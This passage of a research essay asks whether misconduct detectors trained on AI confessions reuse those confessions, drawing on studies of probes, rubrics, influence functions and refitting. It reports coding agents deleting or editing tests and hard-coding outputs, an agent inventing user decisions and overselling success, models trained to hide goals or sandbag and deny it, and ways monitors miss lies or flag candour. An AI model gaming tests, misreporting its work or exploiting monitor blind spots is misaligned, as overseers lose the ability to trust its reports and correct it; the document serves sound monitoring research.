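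A self-report can also enter the rubric word for word. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes judges for 8,600 real coding sessions. To write the rubrics, Transluce gave a language model a rough description of each behaviour and annotated transcripts, then revised the results by hand. The rubric for overselling, meaning claims of success that the evidence doesn't support, includes a session in which a broken tool returned no answers from the user and the agent recorded product decisions anyway. When the user objected, the agent admitted, "I was effectively making up all the decisions myself". The rubric quotes this admission and presents it as a statement of the finding. The agent was replying to a user, not taking part in a confession scheme, but the example shows how one admission can accompany every later judgement that a model makes with the same rubric.

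If the developer uses the judge directly as its detector, the confession affects detection through the judge's instructions, and no new weights are trained. The developer can also train a probe on the judge's verdicts, in which case the confession influences all the labels given under the new category. Written categories can also be used to generate training examples directly. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) built a text classifier that screens users' prompts by turning each subcategory in a written list into matched harmful and harmless prompts. The resulting dataset has about 1.26 million records, so adding one line to the list could produce thousands of new records.

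In the coding agent's case, the detector would lack the category without the self-report, but only if the developer had no other reason to include it. In Jiang and colleagues' test sessions with editable tests, 98.2% of the shortcuts they labelled involved changes to the tests, so a rubric that ignored such changes could miss most of the shortcuts. But published research on coding agents already describes test tampering, so a developer could easily show another source for this category. Confessions may also be a poor source of unfamiliar categories. Barak and colleagues warn that a confession's fixed structure may not bring out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

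### Tuning choices

The developer may keep confessed episodes out of the training set and use them to choose between versions of the detector. Jiang and colleagues built 88 candidate classifiers from 22 layers of the model, two ways of summarising the tokens and two choices of which tokens to include. They ranked the candidates by cross-validation, fitting each on part of the training data and scoring it on the rest. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate validation set. Checkervarty used held-out conversations to decide when to stop training.

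Held-out episodes that the agent confessed to do not enter the sum that produces *w*, but they help the developer decide which *w* to keep. Their influence is stored as a layer number, a stopping point, one of 100 sets of weights, or a threshold. If the agent had not confessed, the developer would have used other episodes to make these choices and might have made the same ones.

Some choices affect a detector more than others. Kramár and colleagues found that picking the best starting point instead of a middling one typically reduced a weighted error measure by 0.003. Probe design mattered far more, with an error of 0.025 for the best design and 0.064 for the simplest. Lowering the threshold can create a flag without changing the weights.

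Developers use a test set to measure a finished detector. Kramár and colleagues set thresholds on validation data and kept separate data for testing. Confessed episodes that appear only in the final test don't change the detector, but they can influence the decision to release it. If the developer adjusts the detector after a poor result, the test episodes have become tuning data.

### Selection for human review

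Finally, the developer can use confessions to choose which logs to have reviewed. It gives reviewers the logs of agents that confessed, withholds the confessions, and asks the reviewers to decide from the logs whether each agent cheated. A reviewer who finds the deleted test judges it independently, but saw that log only because the agent had confessed.

METR's collection of 10,919 agent transcripts shows how selection works without confessions. To find cheating, METR searched for anomalous scores and for keywords such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and used a model to classify some transcripts. People then read every suspected case before it entered the collection as cheating. They reviewed 2,690 transcripts in total. METR presumed the other 8,229 were benign and estimated that about 6% of those labels were wrong. It cautions that, because of how it chose transcripts, the share labelled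 as misbehaviour does not measure how common misbehaviour is.

Statisticians call these selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which cases get labeled. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains the equivalent problem in medicine, where only the patients whom doctors send for a conclusive test get a definite diagnosis. This can bias estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy, even if every conclusive test is correct. Likewise, a detector trained on reviewed logs learns mainly about the kinds of misconduct that agents confess to, however careful the reviewers are.

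Selection can also affect the label. Under a rule like METR's, a transcript that nobody reads counts as benign. If the coding agent had said nothing, its log might have been labeled 0 in the training data instead of the reviewer's 1. When Jiang and colleagues extended their judge's review beyond the sessions selected by an initial screen, they added 8,413 positive labels, about a quarter of the final total.

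### Readouts with a fixed answer

The "self-report probes" described earlier read a model's activations after a scripted question and answer about honesty, so they use the form of a self-report without any admission by the model. Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025) describes one with the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", and *Beyond Liars' Bench* tests a probe with the same exchange. The answer is the same for every transcript, so its wording carries no information about what the model did. The scores differ because the preceding transcript affects how the model processes the question and answer.

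Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, asked a model whether a passage contained, for example, violence, and read the activations just before the model would have replied, so they used no answer at all. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) comes closer to imitating a confession by fitting its probes to scripted questions with honest and deceptive answers. One probe needed only two such pairs. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) says the probe built by Cooney and colleagues instead reads the yes or no that the model itself generates.

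A fixed-answer readout does not in itself use a protected statement, because OpenAI's promise covers what the model "says in its confession", and the developer wrote every word of this exchange. The readout also works whether or not the model confesses, so using it gives the model no new reason to withhold a confession.

One could object that if the model's activations after the question reveal that it cheated, the developer has learned roughly what an honest confession would have told it, without promising anything in return. The objection is strongest for Tillman and Mossing's method, which reads the model's activations at the point of answering, but it applies to some extent to every probe, since probes are meant to find information the model has not stated. A developer could decide to protect internal states as well as statements, but that promise would be much broader than OpenAI's and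 would rule out most monitoring with probes.

Real confessions can still enter such a readout through its training labels, or through the transcript to which the developer appends the question. Jiang and colleagues tested one version that shows the model only the final files and another that includes the full conversation. If the coding agent had already confessed in that conversation, the model in the second version would process the confession before the question, and its activations would depend on the confession.

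### Traces in the data and the weights

Deleting a row from the training data does not change a detector that is already fitted, so the last column of the table assumes that the developer refits the detector after deleting the row.

| Route | Trace in the data | Trace in the weights | Does deleting rows remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed example | The confession's text or activations, as a row | The words or activations of the admission | Yes |
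| Borrowed label | A 0 or 1 attached to an older transcript | The direction in which that transcript moved the weights | Yes, though replacing the label is enough and keeps the transcript |
| Seed for synthetic examples | Invented sessions that may share no words with the confession | Patterns learned from those sessions | Only if the developer can identify and delete every session that came from the seed |
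| Category or rubric | Labels on many unrelated transcripts, and sometimes a quotation in the rubric | The combined effect of those labels | No, unless the developer also removes the category and labels the transcripts again |
| Tuning choices | Confessed episodes in the validation or test set, none in the training set | The choice of layer, stopping point or starting point, with the threshold stored separately | Not by deleting training rows; the developer must remove the episodes from the validation set and choose again |
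| Selection for human review | A reviewer's own label on a transcript chosen because of the confession | The effect of including that transcript, or of changing its default label | Yes, if records show why the reviewer read each transcript |

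## What detectors trained on self-reports pick up

A developer that trains a detector on confessions wants it to find misconduct, but training only finds the weights that best separate examples labelled 1 from those labelled 0. When the labels come from self-reports, the detector may pick up the misconduct itself, such as deleting a test. It may also pick up whether the model judges its own conduct to be wrong, or the act of admitting, with its accompanying wording and activations.

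A later flag on the coding agent is good evidence of cheating only if the detector responds to cheating. If it responds to admissions instead, it could flag the agent for being candid. The relevant experiments used staged admissions, self-ratings or scripted questions, not confessions collected under a promise, so their evidence is indirect.

### Random errors and patterned errors

Suppose that an episode with activations *h* has a true probability *q* of involving misconduct. The model fails to confess to a share *m* of its misconduct, and it confesses in a share *f* of the episodes where it did nothing wrong. If the developer labels every confessed episode 1 and every other episode 0, the detector learns to estimate the probability of a confession, *r*:

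*r* = (1 − *m*)*q* + *f*(1 − *q*) = *f* + (1 − *m* − *f*)*q*

With *m* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.05, an episode with *q* = 0.9 scores 0.725 and one with *q* = 0.5 scores 0.425. The episodes keep the same order as long as *m* + *f* is less than 1. Random errors in confessions therefore compress the scores without changing which episodes look worst, and the developer can compensate by moving the threshold.

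This works only if *m* and *f* are the same for every kind of episode. Errors concentrated in one kind of episode can harm the detector more than a high error rate spread evenly. If the agent always confesses to deleting tests but never to hard-coding (writing the expected outputs into the program instead of computing them), every hard-coded session is labeled 0, and the detector learns to score it like honest work.

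Jiang and colleagues' labels for successful shortcuts count failed attempts as innocent, and they include far fewer positive examples than the labels for attempts. Either difference could have made detectors trained on the success labels rank attempts below honest work. To find out which did, the researchers cut the attempt labels to the same number of positive examples, 294, on the same problems. Probes trained on the 294 attempts still ranked an attempt above an honest session about 94% of the time when they read activations from the code-writing, and 99% of the time when they read them after a scripted question about honesty. Probes trained on the 294 successes did so 44% and 18% of the time, respectively.

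The success-trained probes had learned a real signal. Among sessions that passed the visible tests, they ranked a shortcut above an honest solution 85% and 93% of the time, though only 17 problems allowed the comparison. Among sessions that failed, the figures were 47% and 16%. Asking about honesty did not overcome the problem with the labels, since the probe that did so performed worse than the version that read the code-writing.

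With labels for attempts, it matters much less where the developer reads the activations. Across all test problems, the best probe on the code-writing states scored 0.987, and the two honesty readouts scored 0.990 and 0.993. A classifier using only simple features of the final files scored 0.985, and combining those features with the code-writing probes gave 0.997. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest sessions, the combined detector caught 99% of shortcuts and the honesty readouts caught 91–93%.

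The agents in these sessions were told to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", so the detectors may respond only to obedience to this instruction rather than to cheating. Jiang and colleagues removed the permissive wording and collected new sessions. When the agent could not edit the tests, shortcuts fell from 22% of sessions to 0.9%. Without refitting, the detectors caught 70–87% of the 37 remaining shortcuts and flagged at most 0.4% of the honest sessions. When the agent could edit the tests, it still took shortcuts in about a fifth of sessions, and the detectors caught 76–96% of them.

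This is good evidence that a detector can learn to recognize the conduct itself when its labels come from the files. Labels from confessions might have produced a different result on the same data. In OpenAI's confession format, the model reports whether its answer met its instructions, so an agent that had permission to pass by any means could delete a test and report, with some justification, that it had complied.

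### The act of admitting

Detectors can respond to talk about deception without being trained to. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built probes for Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Their main training set contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which builds on this design, explains that each pair places the same factual statement after an honest and a dishonest system prompt. Researchers discard the last five tokens so that the probe cannot use the truth of the completed statement and has to find a difference in how the model processes the same words.

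Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes on more realistic deception, including cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. This is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat, their probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

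Apollo Research's summary of the work lists honest confessions of earlier deception among the probe's common false alarms. The probe also fired far less on ordinary chat than on responses from the deception scenarios, so Apollo Research suspects it partly detects text *about* deception.

A detector that takes admissions as its positive examples would be trained to make this mistake. If the coding agent later told a user, unprompted, that it had skipped a step, the detector might flag the admission and miss agents that skipped steps without saying so. The risk is greatest when the admissions themselves serve as training examples and smaller when they only supply labels, which a developer can attach to activations from before the admission.

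Apollo Research's variant with a scripted question and answer about deception separated deceptive responses from control responses almost perfectly. But the control responses come from ordinary chat, so this result does not establish that the variant would avoid flagging an honest confession, which contains a lot of talk about deception.

One remedy is to put honest admissions among the innocent examples. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this in their training set of 163,016 transcripts, about three quarters of which they made by adding a follow-up question to an existing conversation. They crossed honest and deceptive first answers with honest and deceptive follow-ups, and labelled each transcript by its final response. They labelled a transcript 0 if the model lied and then admitted it, and 1 if the model answered honestly and then falsely claimed to have lied. This teaches the probe to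 distinguish lying from confessing, but its target is now false statements, so to catch a bad action the researchers have to script a denial after it and measure how false the denial appears.

A detector can also learn traces of how its training examples were collected. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, asked four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, 1,000 factual questions under instructions to answer honestly or falsely. Probes separated the two conditions almost perfectly. But in 29–41% of the examples where the model was told to answer falsely, it gave the correct answer anyway, and the probes scored these examples just as high. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the AUROC was 1.000 on actual lies and 0.998 on correct answers given under an instruction to lie.

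Kumar concludes that the probe detects the deceptive prompt, or perhaps an intention to deceive that the prompt creates, rather than the lie. The same probe scored only 0.46 on lies told in role-play and 0.15 on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs. A developer that took its positive examples from replies to a request for a confession, and its negative examples from ordinary conversations, would risk the same failure, because a probe could separate the two groups by the request alone. The developer could avoid this by requesting a confession report after both good and bad answers, as OpenAI's method allows, and taking both groups of examples from those reports.

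### The model's view of itself

Even a detector that ignores the wording of admissions may learn to track a model's self-assessment instead of its behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) studied models in which the two differ. They started from emergent misalignment, the finding that a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour often behaves badly in unrelated areas too. They fine-tuned six copies of Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, one each on insecure code, risky financial advice, bad medical advice, advice on extreme sports, legal data and security data.

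Each variant answered 350 questions on topics such as stereotypes and dangerous advice, and a judge model rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The researchers then gave each variant descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled more. The financial, sports and medical variants chose the misaligned system in 96–100% of trials. They also gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 87–93% of the questions.

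By the same measure, the insecure-code, security and legal variants gave harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions. All three chose the aligned description every time. On a self-rating scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), they gave scores of 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model, so fine-tuning had moved their self-ratings a little closer to their actual behavior.

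A further test came closer to a confession, which concerns a particular act, than general self-descriptions do. The researchers gave each variant one of its own answers and an invented alternative of the opposite character, then asked which it would be more likely to produce. The financial variant chose its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful. The insecure-code variant chose its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. A smaller replication with Llama 3.1 70B found the same division among the six training sets, though less sharply.

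If a developer pooled all six variants and labelled them by their self-descriptions, it would mark three as misaligned and three as aligned. The security variant, which had the highest harm rate, would enter the training data as an example of good behaviour. Changing the detector's threshold would not fix this error, because it is systematic. None of these models had been through confession training, so the result applies to untrained self-reports, and OpenAI's confessions may be more accurate.

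A developer would want a model's self-reports to draw on its internal states, but even the accurate variants may not have done this. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model playing a malicious character can call itself malicious because the character would, without any access to those states. The label would be right, but the same process might produce wrong labels in other settings.

In a preliminary analysis in an appendix, the researchers computed a harmful-behaviour direction by subtracting the average activations over harmless answers from the average over harmful ones. They built a self-assessment direction in the same way from the self-rating tasks. The two directions were nearly orthogonal within every variant. If they were exactly orthogonal, an answer whose activations lay entirely along the harmful-behaviour direction would score zero on the self-assessment direction, so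 a probe fitted to self-assessment would not detect it.

Orthogonality alone is weak evidence of this. Activations have thousands of entries, and in a space that large almost any two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal. The two directions also come from different tasks with different formats. Weckauff and colleagues ran a more direct test, training a probe on one kind of label and trying it on the other. The results were noisy and depended on the model, and no variant transferred reliably across layers.

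By contrast, each kind of probe worked across variants. Harm probes beat chance on all 30 ordered pairs, and self-assessment probes did even better. But the self-assessment probes may largely have been picking up the answer the model had just given, since they averaged activations over the tokens of the same answer that determined the label and scored above 0.9 from the eighth layer onward. If so, they were closer to detecting the act of admitting than a belief behind it.

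Hollinsworth and colleagues found a similar dependence on belief in probes that were not trained on confessions. They trained a model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs and to deny doing so. The model had this hidden goal only when the system prompt identified the user as an enterprise customer, and it behaved normally with free users. The probes caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers at a threshold that flagged 2% of honest ones. They flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal to free users. The researchers suggest that with free users the model in some sense "believes" it has no hidden goal.

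On another of their models, trained to underperform at mathematics and deny it, the probes had an AUROC of only 0.63. This rose to 0.93 after the researchers put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation. They write that their probes can only be as accurate as the model's own belief. A detector trained on self-reports has the same limit, because a model cannot confess to something it does not believe it did.

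A model may have little information about its own general tendencies. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of how they would act with what they did. The models' direct self-reports had an average correlation of +0.04 with their behaviour, compared with +0.16 for their answers about AI assistants in general. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. They were predicting their behaviour from abstract descriptions, which is harder than reporting an act recorded earlier in the same conversation. These results suggest that a developer should take labels from confessions to specific acts rather than general self-descriptions.

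### How accurate confessions are as labels

OpenAI defines its 4.4% figure as the model "not complying with instructions and then not confessing to it", and treats this as one of four possible outcomes of a test. As worded, this is a joint rate whose denominator includes the cases in which the model behaved well, so it is not *m* in the formula above, which is the share of misbehaviour that goes unconfessed.

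To get the miss rate, a developer has to divide by how often the model misbehaved:

*m* = P(misbehaved and did not confess) / P(misbehaved)

OpenAI's announcement does not give the share of cases in which the model misbehaved, which is needed to convert the 4.4% into a miss rate. If the model misbehaved in half of the cases, it failed to confess 8.8% of its misbehaviour. If it misbehaved in a fifth of them, the miss rate would be 22%, and if in a tenth, 44%. These figures are illustrative, and the conversion would be less simple for an average over several tests with different rates of misbehaviour. Still, 4.4% is compatible with both very good and rather poor labels.

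OpenAI reports how often the model confessed when it had not complied for only one experiment, the word-count experiment. By the end of training, that rate was nearly 100%. The experiment used a single task with an easily stated violation, so it is a favourable case.

OpenAI found that almost all misses occurred when the model was confused, because the instructions were ambiguous or it had not noticed its mistake. Barak and colleagues likewise report that models fail to confess honestly more often after confusion than after intentional misbehaviour. This is reassuring for a developer worried about deliberate cheating, since the most serious cases are the most likely to be labelled correctly. But it also biases the detector toward knowing violations. If an agent deletes a test because it wrongly thinks the test is obsolete, it may not confess, and the developer would then train the detector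 to treat the deletion as innocent.

OpenAI's announcement gives no rate for the opposite error, false confessions, and only describes confession errors as typically benign. Cooney and colleagues measured false confessions in models without confession training. They asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations and promoting itself. On four traits, it falsely confessed in 17.5–20% of answers. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. *f* can therefore differ by a factor of eight between models asked the same questions.

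*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes an example of a false confession. A control model with no implanted flaw gave a specific account of misaligned goals, mostly about maximising engagement and collecting data, with details that largely followed the wording of the question. A reader could not have told from how specific the account was that it was invented.

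When misconduct is rare, a larger share of confessions are false. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, studied a version of Anthropic's Claude that solved mathematics problems properly only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, it said its solution was wrong after 77% of its wrong solutions, but also after 40% of its correct ones. If half of the solutions were wrong, about 66% of these confessions would be true. If a tenth were wrong, only about 18% would be, and most of the episodes that a developer labelled as misconduct because of a confession would be innocent.

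Wang and colleagues also tried to train a model to tell only the truth in a separate channel. They marked the channel with special tags and trained the model on honest answers there. In some versions, they gave the channel a distinctive style or trained the ordinary assistant to lie at the same time. The models still sometimes lied in the channel, and the honesty training also made the ordinary assistant more honest, an effect the researchers call propensity transfer. None of the variants worked better than training the assistant itself to be more honest.

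OpenAI's method also relies on a separate output, so a developer cannot assume from this alone that confessions are truthful. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Wang and colleagues tested models in settings that pressured them to lie, including three where the models were specially trained to lie or conceal something. OpenAI's tests induced bad behaviour, but the model had less reason to hide it afterward. Confession labels are most doubtful when a model has already learned to deny what it is hiding.

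The same study contains the closest example of a text classifier trained on self-reports. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on staged admissions, in which Claude disclosed deceptive instructions or admitted an earlier lie, then used those models to detect falsehoods in other transcripts. Asking the original models to judge their own statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82. The best combination of fine-tuning and prompting raised it to 0.88 in settings that the training data did not cover. Admissions can therefore teach a detector something about lying in general, but the models in this experiment already had most of their ability to detect lies before fine-tuning.

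Jiang and colleagues had an annotator check 305 of their file-based labels without seeing the original verdicts, and the annotator agreed with 97.0% of them. They chose the sample to cover every category, so the figure doesn't give an error rate for the whole collection, but anyone with the files can repeat the check. Checking a confession label requires the same files, and a developer that has examined them can label the episode without the confession.

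### What a flag is worth as evidence

Developers usually state a detector's reliability as its recall (the share of misconduct it catches) and its false-alarm rate. Both depend on the labels in the test set. Suppose an agent cheats 100 times and confesses to 78 of them, matching the 22% miss rate above. The detector flags 90% of the confessed cases but only 20% of the rest, because it has learned what confessed cheating looks like. Its true recall is about 75%. On a test set labelled by confessions, its measured recall would be 90%, and its four correct flags on unconfessed cheating would count as false alarms.

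Even if a developer trained its detector entirely on confessions, it needs a test set labelled from a source other than self-reports before it can say what a flag proves. The test set should include agents that cheated and denied it, agents that confessed to something they did not do, and honest agents describing past mistakes. If the detector gives those honest agents high scores, it is responding to candour, and the developer should not act on its flags.

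A developer with independent labels, as for deleted tests, can measure the detector's accuracy and may find that it is very good, but could also have trained the detector on those labels. If the developer has only the model's own account, as with a goal that nobody planted, it cannot check the detector's flags, and the detector may add little to asking the model. On models with planted goals, Hollinsworth and colleagues' strongest kind of probe had a median AUROC of 0.908. Asking the model whether it had lied, and comparing how likely it was to admit or deny it, gave 0.913. Probes were better at catching sabotage by agents, where the best of them found more bad steps than the models' own answers did at the same false-alarm rate.

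The ban in *Kastigar* applies to derivative evidence however reliable it is, so accuracy does not settle whether the developer may use the flag. Low accuracy adds a problem for a developer that adopts the same rule, because a flag that cannot prove misconduct alone is useful mainly as a reason to open the agent's files and look for the deleted test. That would make the flag an investigatory lead, which the rule also bars.

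## When the detector flags the model that reported

A month after the coding agent admitted deleting a test, the developer has a detector trained partly on that admission. If the developer runs it over old logs, it may flag both the session the agent confessed to and a later one in which the agent tampered with another test and didn't report it. The case for calling the flag derivative evidence is different for each session.

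### The confessed episode and a later one

When the detector flags the session the agent confessed to, the flag gives the developer little evidence beyond the confession itself, because training on that confession raised the session's score.

However, the log of the deletion existed before the agent confessed, and a detector trained only on other sessions might score it just as high. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) provides a way to tell these situations apart. It measures how far a model has memorised a training example by the influence of that example on the model's accuracy on the same example. Applied to a flag on episode *i*, the measure is:

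P(flag on *i* | trained with *i*) − P(flag on *i* | trained without *i*)

The probabilities allow for the random choices made in training. A value near 1 means that the flag only repeats the confession, while a value near 0 means that including the episode in training made little difference. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes the same comparison between two different examples. This measure, called cross-influence, is how much training on example *i* affects the prediction for example *j*, and it is the relevant one for the later session.

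The argument for treating a flag on the later session as derivative is that the developer is using the agent's disclosure to catch the agent. If the admission helped the detector recognise a deleted test, the flag exists partly because the agent was honest.

The argument against protection is that the confession cannot have disclosed the deletion of the second test, which had not yet happened. A rule protecting later conduct might also let an agent confess once to a kind of cheating and make the detector unusable against it from then on. Supporters can reply that a ban on derivative use restricts evidence and leaves the conduct punishable, so the developer may still act on whatever it learns in other ways. That reply works well for deleted tests but less well for a hidden goal that nobody planted, which the developer may have no other way to discover.

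Both arguments are much weaker if the detector would have flagged the session without the report. A developer can test whether it would have, and for a simple probe can start by working through the probe's arithmetic.

### How training examples add up to a score

Suppose the developer fits a logistic regression by minimising the loss given earlier, summed over all examples, plus a penalty of (*λ*/2)‖*w*‖². The penalty is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by *λ*/2, and it discourages large weights. Statisticians call this L2 regularisation. The slope of one example's loss with respect to *w* is (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*h*ᵢ, and the slope of the penalty is *λw*. At the minimum the slopes sum to zero:

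Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*h*ᵢ + *λw* = 0

Rearranging gives the weights:

*w* = (1/*λ*) Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)*h*ᵢ

The probe's score for an episode with activations *h*, before σ converts it to a probability, is therefore:

*w* · *h* + *b* = *b* + Σᵢ (1/*λ*)(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)(*h*ᵢ · *h*)

Each term in the sum is one training example's contribution. It depends on the residual, *y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ (the label minus the probe's prediction), and on how closely the example's activations align with those of the episode. An example labelled 1 raises the score of episodes that resemble it, and one labelled 0 lowers it. The developer can add up the terms from confessions to calculate how much of a flag's score they supply.

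Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved a version of this result for the last layer of a neural network. On an image classifier, the summed contributions reproduced the network's outputs with a correlation of almost 1. They warn that the fit must reach a point of zero slope with high precision. If the developer stops training early, as Checkervarty did with synthetic data, the contributions no longer add up to the score.

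For a neural network, the method covers only part of the confession's effect. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that the method separates the last layer's parameters from all the others. In a fine-tuned text classifier, training on the confession may also have changed those other parameters, and therefore the features that the last layer receives. A probe avoids this problem because its inputs come from the monitored model, which doesn't change when the developer fits the probe.

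Even an exact calculation of the confession's contribution does not show what the score would have been without it. Suppose a probe has one weight, no constant and *λ* = 0.1, and is trained on two examples with *h* = 1 and label 1. One label comes from a confession and the other from the test files. The fitted weight is 2.13, so a new episode with *h* = 1 scores 2.13, and each example contributes half of that, or 1.06. Subtracting the confession's contribution would leave 1.06. But if the developer deletes that example and fits the probe again, the score is 1.63, less than a quarter below the original. The score falls by less than the confession's contribution because the remaining example's residual rises from 0.11 to 0.16, which increases its own contribution.

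### Refitting without the report

The more direct test is to remove the report's material, refit the detector and see whether it still flags the episode. The penalised logistic regression above needs only one fit with the report and one without, because its loss has a single minimum that all careful fits to the same data reach.

Larger probes and text classifiers start from random weights and process their examples in random order. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) points out that training twice on the same dataset can produce different models. A flag that disappears after one refit without the report may have disappeared by chance. The developer has to train many detectors with the report and many without it, then compare how often each group flags the episode.

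*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a statistical test of whether the training data included a given set of examples. If the two groups of scores overlap so much that nobody could tell which group a score came from, the examples had no detectable influence. In the simplest case, both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and a single number, *μ*, gives the distance between their centres in standard deviations.

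Detecting a small influence requires training many detectors. Suppose a confession raises the average score by a fifth of a standard deviation. With 200 detectors in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/200), or 0.1 standard deviations, so the effect is only twice its standard error. Panda and colleagues likewise estimate that the direct method takes hundreds of training runs with the examples and hundreds without. That takes a lot of compute for a large text classifier but is feasible for many probes, since Kramár and colleagues already train each probe design from 100 random starts.

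A developer can reduce the noise by pairing the runs. *LoRIF* (2026) tested removing each of 50 training examples, one at a time, from a small language model's training data. For each of 50 random seeds, the researchers trained one model on all the data and 50 models with one example missing, 2,550 runs in total. Within each seed, all the models had the same starting weights and the same order and grouping of the data, so differences between them came from the missing example. The researchers then averaged these differences over the seeds.

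A change in training data can alter how often a detector flags an episode even if the average score stays the same. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found training examples whose removal barely moved a model's average output but greatly increased its spread across runs. If a detector's scores are normally distributed and an episode's average score is one standard deviation below the threshold, about 16% of fits flag it. If the spread doubles and the average stays the same, about 31% do. The developer should therefore compare the share of fits that flag the episode as well as the mean score.

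If the developer selected its original detector from 100 candidates, the refit should repeat that selection too, because selection can change how much removing a data point affects the final detector. Panda and colleagues imagine one data point whose removal always improves accuracy by 0.1%, and another whose removal improves it by 1% but only one time in ten. The average effect is the same, but a developer that trains once will probably notice only the first, while one that trains many times and keeps the best model will benefit from the second.

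One refit also cannot check every flag independently. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that everything measured on a single training run shares that run's noise. If a developer re-examines 1,000 flags with one refitted detector and 900 are still flagged, a different seed might have changed many of those results together.

The refit must also remove any synthetic sessions, categories or choices of logs that followed from the confession, since deleting only its row leaves them in place. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in systems that collect data as they learn. Removing one item can change what such a system gathers afterwards, and replaying the old log without that item misses this effect. The developer must also decide whether to leave the confessed session out of the refit or include it with the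 label 0.

### Estimates for large classifiers

When refitting costs too much, researchers estimate its result with influence functions. These calculate how the trained parameters would shift if one example counted for slightly less. In the standard form, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive, removing example *k* from *N* examples shifts the parameters by about:

(1/*N*) *H*⁻¹∇ℓₖ

Here ∇ℓₖ is the slope of that example's loss, and *H* is the matrix that describes how the average loss curves around the fitted parameters. Unlike a contribution, this estimate accounts for the response of the other examples. For a small probe, the developer can compute the estimate directly and compare it with a refit. For a language model, *H* is far too large to compute directly, so researchers have to approximate it.

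The derivation assumes a loss with one minimum, which large networks don't have. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) explains that in practice the method approximates the proximal Bregman response, roughly the change in a model that has to stay close to its present state, rather than the effect of retraining without the example. The study checked its influence scores by training 270 small language models with different groups of data removed, and reports that it couldn't do this at a larger scale on its budget. It also warns that the scores may miss redundant examples, which have a measurable effect only when the whole group is removed.

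Tests of these methods give mixed results. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them by retraining GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data. The examples that the methods ranked as influential were relevant on average but did not always have the property under study, and the results varied between settings. In a small image experiment, Panda and colleagues changed only the order of two training examples. One example received a high influence score when it came early and a much lower score when it came later. Their own method was more consistent, and on Llama-3.1-8B it reliably picked out poisoned examples that had changed the model's opinions.

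Influence estimates are therefore useful for finding confessions that may have mattered. But a developer with *Kastigar*'s burden of proof would have to show that a confession did not matter, and influence estimates are poor evidence of that.

### An example with two axes

The effect of refitting is easiest to follow with a mass-mean probe, whose weights are the average of the positive examples minus the average of the negatives. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a real direction of this type, computed from simple synthetic code examples, that accompanies reward hacking in open models. The numbers below are invented.

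Suppose that activations have only two entries. The first measures misconduct and the second measures the act of admitting. The negative examples centre on (0, 0). The developer has 100 positive examples. Of these, 80 come from independent file checks and centre on (2, 0). The other 20 are activations recorded during confessions and centre on (1, 3). The average of all 100 is:

0.8 × (2, 0) + 0.2 × (1, 3) = (1.8, 0.6)

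These are also the probe's weights, because the negative average is zero. The developer sets the threshold at the score of the midpoint between the two averages. The midpoint is (0.9, 0.3), so the threshold is 1.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.8. Without the confessions, the weights are (2, 0), the midpoint is (1, 0) and the threshold is 2.

| Episode | Score with confessions (threshold 1.8) | Score without confessions (threshold 2) | Flagged by |
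|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 1), some misconduct and some talk of it | 2.22 | 1.80 | Full probe only |
| (1.5, 0), clear misconduct and no admission | 2.70 | 3.00 | Both probes |
| (0.2, 4), an honest admission with little misconduct | 2.76 | 0.40 | Full probe only |

The flag on (0.9, 1) depends on the confessions, but the flag on (1.5, 0), the episode most like an agent quietly deleting another test, does not. The full probe wrongly flags the honest admission and gives it the highest score of the three, almost entirely because training on the confessions made the probe respond to admitting.

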